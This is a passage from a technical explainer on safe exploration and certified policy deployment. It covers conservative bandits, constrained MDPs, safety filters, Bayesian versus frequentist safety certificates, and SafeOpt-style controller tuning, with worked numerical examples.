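Repeated decisions within a single episode raise a similar problem. Suppose a session consists of 100 recommendations, and the company wants at most 1% of sessions to contain an unsuitable one. It has records of sessions run by the candidate, and none contains an unsuitable recommendation.

One approach is to bound the violation rate at each step separately and add the 100 bounds. The union bound allows each step's bound a failure probability of δ/100. Each bound must also be below 0.01% for the total to stay below 1%. The zero-failure formula then requires about 76,000 clean sessions.

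As with several guardrails, the company doesn't need to divide δ among the steps if it deploys only when every step passes its own 0.01% limit, because a candidate that breaks the 1% limit must exceed 0.01% on at least one step. But the single-step limits are still far too strict, because they are set as if violations might occur at every step at the highest rate the data allow.

The better approach is to record one number per session, 1 if any violation occurred and 0 otherwise. The company then tests only the share of sessions with a violation against 1%, using the full δ.

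| Test at δ = 0.05 | Clean sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 100 separate bounds at δ/100, added together | 76,000 |
| 100 separate limits of 0.01%, each at the full δ | 30,000 |
| One indicator for any violation in the session | 299 |

The single indicator also requires no assumption about how violations at different steps are related, only that sessions are independent. However, the limit must apply to whole sessions. Suppose the company instead allows a 1% violation rate at each step. A candidate with an independent 0.5% violation rate at every step meets that limit, but 39% of its sessions contain a violation, so a 1% limit on sessions would reject it.

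With records from an old policy, each session's violation indicator must be weighted by the product of 100 probability ratios, one per step. If the candidate is at most 1.1 times as likely as the old policy to take any action, that weight can reach about 13,800. The company can reduce the noise by multiplying only the ratios up to the step where the first violation occurred. Each session still produces one number, which averages to the candidate's violation rate, so a single test at the full δ is enough.

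## Learning on the job without falling below the baseline

Gated deployment works only if the old policy sometimes takes the new policy's actions. A website that has never shown a certain page has no records of it, so the only way to find out whether the page is good is to show it to visitors. The system then has to learn while in use, so its operator needs a limit on how much it can lose.

The usual measure of the loss is regret:

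regret after n rounds = n × μ* − (sum of the average rewards of the n actions taken)

where μ* is the average reward of the best action. Every learner has some regret, because it must try poor actions to discover that they are poor. The price of a safety guarantee is the extra regret that it causes. If the extra regret stops growing, or grows more slowly than n, the loss per round shrinks towards zero and the price is a delay. If it grows in proportion to n, the price is permanent.

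### Saving up before exploring

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants a better website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the action it picked. One action is the baseline, and the company knows its average reward, μ₀, from long use. The learner must satisfy

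total expected reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

at every round t, with probability at least 1 − δ for all rounds together. The allowed shortfall, α, is 0.1 for this company.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on UCB, a standard method that picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound. Each round goes as follows:

1. UCB proposes an action.
2. The algorithm adds up lower confidence bounds on the rewards of all the actions taken so far and of the proposed one, then subtracts (1 − α) × t × μ₀.
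3. If the result is zero or more, the algorithm takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose a helpdesk's usual fix solves 50% of problems, a new fix solves 60%, and α is 0.1. The floor is then 0.45 solved problems per request, so each request handled with the usual fix adds 0.05 to the margin above the floor. The helpdesk knows nothing about the new fix, so its lower bound on that fix's success rate is 0, and trying it reduces the margin by 0.45. The helpdesk has to use the usual fix nine times before it can try the new one on the tenth request, and nine more times before the next try.

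The table continues the run on typical data, where the new fix succeeds in 60% of tries. The lower bound uses Hoeffding's margin, with δ = 0.05 spread over all the tries.

| Tries of the new fix so far | Lower bound on its success rate | Uses of the usual fix needed before the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 99 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 158 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 190 |
| 90 | 0.34 | 198 |
| 150 | 0.39 | 177 |

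Once the lower bound rises above 0, the learner revalues all its earlier tries at the higher figure, so the account recovers. After request 285 it never needs the usual fix again. By then it has used the usual fix 198 times, losing 0.1 solved problems each time, or about 20 in all, compared with a learner without the floor, which would have used the new fix from the start. The loss is the same whether the helpdesk goes on to handle 1,000 requests or a million, because the floor only delays full use of the new fix.

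The floor helps when the new fix is bad. If the fix never worked, either learner would drop it after 18 failures, but the floor would spread those failures over 180 requests instead of the helpdesk's first 18.

The allowed shortfall matters far more than the confidence level:

| Allowed shortfall α | Failure probability δ | Uses of the usual fix | Solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 67 | 7 |
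| 10% | 0.05 | 198 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.001 | 272 | 27 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 506 | 51 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 3,191 | 319 |

At α = 0, the usual fix builds up no budget for exploration, so the learner never tries anything new and the helpdesk forgoes 0.1 solved problems per request indefinitely. A small positive α can have nearly the same effect on a short-lived system. If the helpdesk's software changes every 3,000 requests, learning under a 1% allowance takes up the whole period.

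### The extra term in the regret

With K alternatives to the baseline, Wu and colleagues prove that the regret after n rounds is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a logarithmic factor that depends on n and δ. Ordinary UCB already has the left-hand term. The right-hand term is the price of the constraint, and it grows with time only through L. The denominator αμ₀ is the amount that one baseline round adds to the account. A more detailed version of the bound also multiplies the extra term by the baseline's shortfall from the best action, so a long wait loses little if the baseline is nearly optimal.

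A simpler method is to play the baseline until the reward accumulated above the required minimum covers the largest loss UCB could incur, then run UCB without restriction. This multiplies UCB's regret by about 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding a term to it. With four alternatives, 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and αμ₀ = 0.05, the baseline phase would last about 9,100 rounds, even ignoring constant factors.

Better algorithms can't remove the extra term. Wu and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, any method that meets the constraint has regret of at least K/(51.5 αμ₀) on some problem. The constant 1/51.5 is small, so the bound is better evidence of how the loss depends on α than of how large the loss is. When an adversary may choose the rewards, their method's extra term grows with 1/(αμ₀)², and they could not tell whether a better algorithm would avoid this.

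In simulations where the baseline had a mean reward of 0.5 and the alternatives had mean rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, Conservative UCB with α = 0.1 eventually performed almost as well as UCB. Having to learn the baseline's reward made little difference. An algorithm that had to meet the floor only in the last round did much better on average because it could explore early, but it fell below the floor in the early rounds.

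The floor can be checked at some rounds, rather than at every round or only the last. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon et al., 2020) checks it only at set points and reports lower regret. In the helpdesk example, a single check at request 1,000 would remove the whole loss of 20. The learner could try the new fix from the first request, because returning to the usual fix would always make up the worst possible shortfall before the check.

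Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers the average rewards of the chosen actions, not the rewards the company actually receives, which also depend on luck. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the received rewards instead, and the extra regret still does not grow with the number of rounds.

### When actions change what happens next

In a bandit, one try can lose at most one reward. In full reinforcement learning, an action can lead to a state from which even the baseline takes a long time to recover. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) applies the floor to the expected reward of the particular sequence of policies the learner has used so far. Actual rewards are unsuitable because even the optimal policy can have a run of bad luck, and the learner's average over many possible runs is unsuitable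 because the learner sees only one run.

The learner now has to estimate how the environment responds to actions. It uses its records to build a set of plausible models, as in safe policy improvement, and computes each past policy's reward in the least favourable one. It also subtracts an allowance for the time a policy takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, because the learner may start the policy in a bad state. Finally, it has to predict how long the proposed policy will run, so the algorithm, CUCRL2, limits each policy's run to at most one step longer than the previous run.

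If the task never resets, the number of steps spent on the baseline can grow like √T over T steps, whereas in a bandit it hardly grows. The total regret also grows like √T, as it does for the unconstrained algorithm, UCRL2, so the loss per step shrinks to zero. The proof requires that every policy eventually reaches every state, and its bound includes the longest time any policy takes to get from one state to another. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this is necessary.

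If the task resets after a fixed number of steps, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. It is at most proportional to

ln(T/δ) / ( α r (Δ + α r) )

where r is the baseline's return and Δ is its shortfall from the best policy. When the baseline is nearly optimal, halving α roughly quadruples the bound. The constants are too large for planning. For a grid of 12 squares with ten-step episodes and α = 0.05, the full formula allows more than 100 billion baseline episodes. The experiment on such a grid ran for about 3,000.

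The experiments compared the cautious algorithms with their unconstrained versions:

| Task | Baseline's reward per step | Best possible | α | How often the unconstrained learner was below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock for a warehouse | 0.565 | 0.603 | several values | A significant share of the first 15,000 steps |
| Maintaining machine parts | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 53% of the first 140,000 steps |
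| Grid with a trap | not given | not given | 0.05 | 83% of the first 300 episodes |

The cautious learner never fell below the floor in the stock and maintenance tasks. In the stock task, its regret at first grew exactly as fast as the baseline's. It then alternated between the baseline and new policies, and eventually behaved like the unconstrained learner. It switched sooner at larger values of α. Each step with the baseline lost 0.038, so 10,000 such steps would lose 380 out of a possible 6,030.

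In the maintenance task, α was so small that over 140,000 steps the learner could fall behind the baseline by only as much reward as the baseline earns in 140 steps. The unconstrained learner improved faster, but it caused several complete system failures.

### A separate limit on harm

With a floor on total reward, a learner can use earlier good results to offset later bad ones. A limit on harm often doesn't allow this, because a safe day for one patient does not make up for a harmful day for another. Designers can instead require the learner to stay within the limit in every episode, including during learning.

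How fast they can learn depends on the slack, here the distance between the baseline's expected harm and the limit. In the clinic example, the limit is 5%, the default treatment harms 1% of patients, and the ambitious one harms 9%, though the clinic doesn't know this. Before it has any records of the ambitious treatment, the clinic must allow for the possibility that it harms everyone. It can then give it to at most 0.04/0.99 = 4% of patients, so it needs about 2,500 patients to try the treatment on 100. If the default harmed 4%, the share would be 1% and the clinic would need 9,600 patients. If nine of the 100 suffered harm, a 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be about 15%. The clinic could then raise the share to 28% if its default harmed 1% of patients, but only to 9% if its default harmed 4%.

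*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends this to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm needs a baseline with a known cost below the limit. It estimates rewards optimistically to encourage exploration and costs pessimistically to stay safe. It plays the baseline until its pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit. After that, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With probability 1 − δ, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit.

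Over N episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of the order of

(H³ / slack) × √(S³AN)

plus a term that does not grow with N beyond logarithms. The slack is in the denominator because, as in the clinic calculation, the reward lost depends on the margin divided by the slack. The margin after k episodes shrinks like 1/√k, and adding up 1/√k over N episodes gives about 2√N.

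A small slack lengthens the initial phase even more, because the margin must fall below half the slack, and the data needed for that grow with 1/slack². The table applies the algorithm's formula with δ = 0.05 to a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step.

| Slack, in total cost per episode | Visits needed to each state at each step before the learner leaves the baseline |
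|---|---|
| 2 | 34 million |
| 1 | 144 million |
| 0.5 | 600 million |

Later work improved the other factors but kept the 1/slack factor. In 2022, the DOPE algorithm reduced √S³ to S. Yu, Lee and colleagues then reduced H³ to H^2.5 in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) by using the variance of the estimates instead of their largest possible value. When the slack is a fixed fraction of H, their bound is within a factor of about √S of the best possible guarantee for an unconstrained learner. The bound in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations* (2021) has the same 1/slack factor for objectives that are not simple sums of rewards.

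Algorithms that tolerate some violations avoid this factor, but their total violation can grow like √N. Liu and colleagues also give a method for users who know that a safe policy exists but not which one it is. It breaks the limit in early episodes, but its total violation stays bounded however long it runs. With any positive slack, full safety causes only a delay, because the loss per episode shrinks like 1/√N. With no slack, the learner has no room to explore and the loss is permanent.

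### A safety filter that costs nothing in the long run

A safety filter is a program that checks each action before a system takes it and replaces any action that could lead to a failure. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not make the learned policy worse, though engineers often assume it does. If a learning algorithm trains with the filter on and runs with the same filter afterwards, its return approaches that of the best safe policy.

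The proof uses the largest set of states in which the system can stay forever without failing. A perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the system in this set and replaces any other action with one that is. A learner behind the filter can therefore do everything a safe policy can do and nothing else, so the best possible result is the same for both. The learner doesn't need to know that the filter exists.

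The theorem assumes that a perfect filter is available from the start, that training begins inside the safe set and that the environment does not change. It also defines safety as a failure probability of exactly zero. The clinic could not use the theorem, because even the default treatment harms 1% of patients, so the safe set would be empty. Someone also still has to learn what is safe in order to build the filter before training starts.

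Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems. In one, a small car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter do not scale beyond about six state variables, and these tasks have more than 40, so the researchers trained two approximate filters in simulation. One uses a neural network to judge whether a state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car can still come to a stop.

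| Method | Safety violations in training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based filter | None in either task | Equal to the best on the goal task, highest on the circle task |
| Neural-network filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Equal to the unfiltered learner or better |
| Learner without a filter, episode ends at a violation | Many | Similar to the neural-network filter |
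| Constrained policy optimization, which limits expected cost | Many | Much lower in the same training time, though it caught up on the goal task with more |

Each result is an average of five runs. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster, probably because moving fast near the circle often ends at the wall and the filter removed those wasted attempts. The theorem covers only the final return and does not limit how long learning takes.

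If the filter is stricter than necessary, the loss in performance is permanent. A filter that keeps a robot a metre from every obstacle when half a metre is safe may close off the shortest route, and training within the filter will never show that the route was usable.

### Learning what is safe from sampled models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that has no ready-made filter. It starts with a rough model of the system, a known bound on that model's error, and at least one policy whose cost stays below the limit by some margin in every plausible version of the model. The learner draws many versions at random from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of possible functions. It runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit in every sampled version. As data arrive,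 it trims the versions to fit them.

The learner also has to explore, so each policy must visit enough uncertain situations to meet a minimum. When no safe policy can meet that minimum, the learner stops learning and deploys the policy with the highest predicted reward. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy it runs keeps its expected cost within the limit.

The guarantee holds only if at least one sampled version is very close to the real system. For a system with four state variables and a prior error bound of 2, the formula requires about 8,900 versions at δ = 0.05, not counting the extra versions needed for a close match. A smaller slack requires a closer match, and therefore more versions. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

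In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both. A neural-network version, which the proof does not cover, had to steer a remote-controlled racing car around a pile of tyres. Starting from recorded drives, it improved on its initial policy and stayed within its collision limit in all three runs.

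Unlike the safety-filter theorem, this guarantee comes with a permanent loss of reward. The final policy nearly matches the best policy that stays a set margin below the limit, rather than the best safe policy. More data and more sampled versions can shrink this margin, but some of it remains at any fixed setting. In the clinic, where each 0.01 of harm rate was worth 0.125 of reward, a remaining margin of 0.004 would permanently reduce reward by 0.05 per patient.

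The guarantee also compares the final policy only with policies that the learner can reach from its starting policies by small changes, each of them safe. Suppose a robot starts out walking and could also run safely, but often falls at speeds in between. The guarantee then does not cover running, however much data the robot collects.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the learner mix policies at random. A robot that walks in 99% of episodes and runs in 1% has an expected cost close to that of walking, even if running is dangerous. It can gather evidence about running without passing through the speeds at which it falls. This satisfies a limit on average cost, but it would break a rule against any possible failure, because the robot takes the full risk of running in 1% of episodes.

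## Bayesian and frequentist certificates compared on the same problems

Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration always needs prior knowledge, such as the rough model their learner starts with, because nobody can certify a policy without some assumption about how the system behaves. A frequentist method uses prior knowledge to rule out some environments, then guards against all the rest. A Bayesian method uses it to assign each environment a probability, forming a prior distribution that the data then update to a posterior.

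The two kinds of certificate make different promises:

frequentist: Pr(certifying an unsafe policy | environment) ≤ δ, for every possible environment

Bayesian: Pr(the certified policy is unsafe | data) ≤ δ, for every data set that leads to a certificate

*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) explains that frequentist methods treat the environment as fixed and the data as random, while Bayesian methods treat the data as fixed and the environment as random. The Bayesian error rate is therefore an average over environments, and it is correct only if the prior is correct.

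Neither a frequentist nor a Bayesian guarantee implies the other. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidates at δ = 0.05, where 900 are just over the limit and 100 are safe with an even chance of passing. On average, a frequentist test passes 45 unsafe candidates and 50 safe ones, so nearly half of its certificates are wrong. A Bayesian who knew that most candidates were unsafe would demand more evidence before certifying any of them.

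A Bayesian also doesn't divide δ among candidates or repeated tests, because the posterior already accounts for all the data, however the company chose what to test and when to stop. In the clinic example, dividing δ among 1,000 candidates lowered the largest certified a from 0.35 to 0.18, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior for each candidate would stay near 0.35. Not dividing δ raises the frequentist error rate, however. With a flat prior, the Bayesian rule is almost the same as an ordinary normal test, so a candidate exactly at the limit has the same 17% chance of passing one of ten tests. The Bayesian guarantee still holds because a flat prior makes candidates that close to the limit very rare.

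### One hundred clean tests

Suppose a policy goes through 100 tests without causing harm. The zero-failure formula gives a frequentist 95% limit of 2.95% on its harm rate. A Bayesian usually describes prior belief about a harm rate with a Beta(a, b) distribution, in which a acts like a count of earlier harms and b like a count of earlier clean tests. After n clean tests the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and the upper limit is the point with 95% of the distribution below it. For a = 1 this is

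limit = 1 − δ^(1/(b + n))

The same formula with b = 0 gives the frequentist limit. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all harm rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), another common default, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. Adding the equivalent of 200 earlier clean tests to the uniform prior gives Beta(1, 201).

| Prior | Calculation | 95% limit | Chance that a policy just over this limit has 100 clean tests |
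|---|---|---|---|
| None (frequentist) | 1 − 0.05^(1/100) | 2.95% | 5% |
| Uniform | 1 − 0.05^(1/101) | 2.92% | 5% |
| Jeffreys | 95% point of Beta(0.5, 100.5) | 1.9% | 15% |
| 200 earlier clean tests | 1 − 0.05^(1/301) | 1.0% | 37% |

The last column shows the frequentist error rate of each limit. The uniform prior is almost exactly as strict as the frequentist test. The Jeffreys prior gives a limit a third lower, but at three times the error rate for policies close to that limit.

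### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the company wants to certify a harm rate of at most 1%. The frequentist method needs 299 clean tests, while the Bayesian method with a prior worth 200 tests needs only 98. If the 200 earlier tests were of the same policy under the same conditions, a frequentist would count them too, and the two methods would need almost the same number of new tests. The numbers differ when the earlier tests were of something else, such as last year's version of the policy.

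If harm rates follow the prior, 4.9% of the certificates issued after 100 clean tests are wrong, as promised. If the new version is worse than the old one, the error rate can be much higher. A version with a true harm rate just over 1% passes 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% passes 13% of the time. A prior equivalent to 300 clean tests would put the limit below 1% before any new test, so the company would certify every candidate without testing it.

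More data make the choice of a mild prior unimportant. With the clinic's 1,000 cases and 5% limit, the uniform prior passes a candidate with up to 38 harms, the same as Clopper–Pearson. The prior worth 200 clean cases still passes candidates with more harms, up to 47. On typical data, this raises the largest certified a from 0.35 to 0.46, a gain of 0.11 in reward per patient, but it also raises the chance of certifying a policy just over the limit from 4% to 37%.

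### The percentile criterion for learned models

The same choice arises when the unknown is a whole set of transition probabilities. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied how a policy's actual performance differs from the designer's expectations when the model comes from data. The percentile criterion, which later papers trace to them, selects the policy with the largest value of y that satisfies

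Pr( return of the policy in model P ≥ y | data ) ≥ 1 − δ

One can estimate y for a given policy by drawing 1,000 models from the posterior, calculating the policy's return in each and, at δ = 0.05, taking the 50th lowest return. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that finding the policy with the highest y is NP-hard.

Researchers usually optimise the worst-case return over a set of plausible models, as in safe policy improvement. If the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, the result is a valid lower bound, but often a very low one. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one action and three possible outcomes. Outcomes 1 and 2 each earn 0.25, and outcome 3 loses 1. The posterior weights the outcomes as if they had been observed 10, 10 and 1 times, so the average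 return is 0.19.

At 80% confidence, their set contains every model whose probabilities differ from the average ones by at most 0.277 in total. The worst model in it gives outcome 3 a probability of 0.18, for a guaranteed return of 0.025. The posterior for outcome 3 alone gives a much better guarantee. Its probability is below 0.077 with 80% confidence, so the return is at least 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 = 0.15. (Lobo and colleagues give 0.17.)

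The set is too wide because most of the uncertainty is about how probability is split between outcomes 1 and 2, which earn the same. The set has to cover that uncertainty, and the worst-case calculation then uses the set's full width to make outcome 3 more likely.

Petrik and Russell give two reasons why sets built to contain the true model are larger than safety requires. Such a set protects the estimate for every possible assignment of values to states, although only the values the algorithm computes matter. It also gives a valid bound for every policy at once, although the user will deploy only one. A Bayesian can drop both requirements because the computed policy and its values are fixed once the data are fixed. A frequentist can get a similar benefit by splitting the data.

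### Smaller sets and higher guarantees

The algorithm that Petrik and Russell propose, RSVF, builds the sets and the policy together:

1. Start with a guess at the value of each state.
2. For each state-action pair, use posterior draws to find a low estimate of the next state's average value, one that the truth exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(number of pairs).
3. Build the smallest set of transition probabilities whose worst case is at least as low as that estimate. Do this for all the value guesses so far at once.
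4. Find the best policy against the worst case in these sets, and calculate its state values.
5. Stop if the sets are wide enough for the new values. Otherwise add those values to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never end, so after a set number of rounds the algorithm can use ordinary Bayesian sets for the pairs that still fail.

Petrik and Russell compared RSVF with ordinary Bayesian sets and with frequentist sets based on Hoeffding's inequality. RSVF gave the highest guaranteed returns and Hoeffding's sets the lowest. In Riverswim, a standard problem in which a swimmer moves against a current, ordinary Bayesian sets with a uniform prior were only slightly better than Hoeffding's, while RSVF was much better. Ordinary Bayesian sets also improved with an informative prior, in a problem about controlling a growing population. Most of the gain in Riverswim therefore came from protecting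 only one policy, and prior knowledge gave a separate gain in the population problem.

In a test with a single action and five possible next states, the true return fell below RSVF's 95% guarantee about 5% of the time and never fell below the other two methods' guarantees. In the full problems, the true return never fell below any method's guarantee, so even RSVF was stricter than necessary.

Lobo and colleagues then removed the sets from the calculation. Their algorithm works backwards through the problem like ordinary planning, but replaces each action's average value with a low percentile of its value over the posterior draws. Dividing δ by the number of states makes the result a valid lower bound. They also prove that, at 95% confidence and with plenty of data, an ordinary Bayesian set must extend at least 1.9 times as far in some direction as the set implicit in their method if an action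 has 5 possible next states, and 5 times as far if it has 50. Making up that factor of 5 takes about 25 times the data.

The table shows the return that each method's policy reached or exceeded in 95% of test models. The weighted sets, from *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, give more weight to errors in some next states than in others. In the population problem, all returns are negative because they measure costs.

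| Method | Riverswim | Inventory | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Bayesian sets, weighted | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Bayesian sets, unweighted | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding sets | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

In the inventory problem, using Hoeffding's sets eliminated the whole profit, and the results from the two kinds of Bayesian set differed by 84. The percentile method did best at strict confidence levels. At 70% confidence, a method that optimises a softer average and has no guarantee did better than the percentile method on Riverswim and the population problem.

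These comparisons favour the Bayesian methods in one respect, because neither experiment could show the effect of a wrong prior. Lobo and colleagues drew their test models from the same posterior that the algorithms used, and Petrik and Russell drew the true probabilities in their single-action tests from the prior.

### Tuning a robot controller with SafeOpt

An engineer tuning a robot's controller can try only a few dozen settings, and a bad one may crash the robot. SafeOpt (Sui et al., 2015), a popular method for this problem, starts from a setting known to be safe and must never try one whose performance is below a threshold h.

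The method predicts performance with a Gaussian process. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how similar the results of two settings should be given the distance between them, and this choice is the prior. For each setting, the model then gives a predicted performance μ and a standard deviation σ. SafeOpt treats a setting as safe if

μ − βσ ≥ h

or if it is close enough to such a setting, given a limit on how fast performance can change. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or might show that further settings are safe, it tries the one with the most uncertain performance and updates the model.

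The factor β sets the width of the bounds, and Bayesian and frequentist guarantees need very different values of it. Suppose the engineer wants a 99% probability that all 20 trials are safe. If the prior is right, performance at each setting is normally distributed given the data, so each trial can have a failure probability of 0.01/20 = 0.0005, which means β = 3.3. As in RSVF, the bounds only need to hold at the settings tried.

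The frequentist promise has to hold for any performance function that is not too irregular. A quantity called the norm measures how large and how uneven a function is relative to the kernel. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which applies SafeOpt to robots, notes that its safety theorem would hold even if an adversary had chosen the function, as long as its norm is at most B. The bound that Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) recommend in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* is

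β = B + (R/√λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

where R is a limit on the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the model assumes, K contains the kernel's similarities between the settings tried so far, I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. B enters directly because a function of norm 10 can be ten standard deviations below the prediction at a setting that the robot has never tried.

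With B = 10, R = λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, β is about 10.4 after one trial and at most 11.0 after 20. Lowering δ to 0.001 adds less than 0.1. Nearly all the width comes from the assumption about the norm.

Engineers mostly use neither calculation. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the proven bound with a rule-of-thumb value, such as β = 2, 3 or 4. If the prior were right, β = 3 would give about a 97% chance of staying safe over 20 trials, and β = 4 about 99.9%. With β = 2, each trial could have a 2.3% chance of failing. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that users of a related method also usually fix β, because the values from theory can lead to too much exploration.

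### What the rules of thumb cost

Fiedler and colleagues first checked the bounds themselves. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 data sets of 100 points from each and applied β = 2. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere in 27% of data sets, though this rate varied greatly between functions.

They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. Final performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the best possible value that SafeOpt covered. The β column uses the formula above.

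| Version | β | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm limit too low, B = 2.5 | 2.9 to 3.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Correct norm limit, B = 10 | 10.4 to 11.0 | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Norm limit too high, B = 20 | 20.4 to 21.0 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

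Using the proven bound instead of the rule of thumb lowered performance by about six percentage points and prevented nearly a third of the runs from starting. Overstating the norm by a factor of two lowered performance by another six points. None of the million runs with the correct limit was unsafe, although δ allowed 1% to be.

Testing β = 2 on functions that were not drawn from the prior is realistic, because an engineer's robot isn't drawn from the prior either, though a Bayesian could object that the test was unfair. Even with the correct norm limit, failures occurred when the kernel's length scale was four times the true value.

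Engineers also have no way to find the right value of B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an estimate of B. If engineers set B too low, the robot can crash, and too high a value can keep it from ever leaving its starting setting.

### Replacing the norm with a slope

Their remedy, LoSBO, takes the model out of the safety decision. It needs a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at one setting, it treats another as safe if

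y − E − L × distance ≥ h

If the threshold is 0, the measured performance is 0.5, E is 0.1 and L is 2, then every setting within 0.2 of the measured one is safe. The Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or a small β can slow the search but can't cause a crash. If L and E are right, the guarantee holds with certainty, not with probability 1 − δ.

In the same experiment, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.9% of the possible performance, more than any version of SafeOpt. The certificate did not reduce performance here, because LoSBO could explore with β = 2 while the slope limit L kept it safe. However, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which no engineer could do. Setting L too low would cause crashes, as setting B too low does.

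A slope limit has the advantage that engineers can reason about it. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physics or detailed simulations. The noise limit can be harder to derive, because normally distributed noise has no maximum.

### Replies since 2024

Some work keeps the norm and tries to estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee that covers all rounds together. In each round, the 2025 algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses one of their largest norms as B. It needs at least 93 such functions to be 95% confident that B is high enough with 95% probability. The method tuned controllers in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum,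 and Tokmak and colleagues report that it was safer and performed better than SafeOpt with a guessed norm.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. This frequentist bound therefore relies on a prior belief about which functions are likely. If the robot's performance is more irregular than the random functions, B can be too low, and the error may go unnoticed until a trial fails.

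Other work reduces the performance loss by tightening the bound or relaxing its assumptions about noise. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared its own bound with older ones in a simulated control task at δ = 0.001, and a 2013 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori had the lowest success rate. The formula for β above comes from the same 2013 work, so part of the loss that Fiedler and colleagues measured may come from a loose bound. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) covers more kinds of noise, but its proof still uses the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each trial separately, so an engineer who wants 20 safe trials must add up their failure probabilities.

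### Which belief to rely on, and how to test it

The best argument for a prior is that it uses knowledge that would otherwise go unused. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes a kernel, built from simulations, that reduced a search over 50 parameters to one over 2, and a soft robot that learned faster by starting from a similar robot's results. Fewer trials mean fewer chances of a crash. The frequentist certificate for a robot also depends on a belief about the value of B, so avoiding a prior doesn't remove the need for judgement.

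The case against Bayesian certificates is that the people a policy may harm have no reason to share its designer's beliefs. The frequentist error rate holds regardless of those beliefs. Priors also often contain less knowledge than their defenders suggest. Of the 110 hardware studies in the same review, only three reported a prior mean other than zero or a constant, although some put knowledge into the kernel instead.

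For counting harms, the frequentist argument is stronger, because the binomial test requires no prior belief about the harm rate and the number of extra tests is known. For tuning a robot, both approaches require an assumption about unknown functions, and the safer assumption is the one an engineer can check. A limit on a function's slope is usually easier to check than a bound on its norm.

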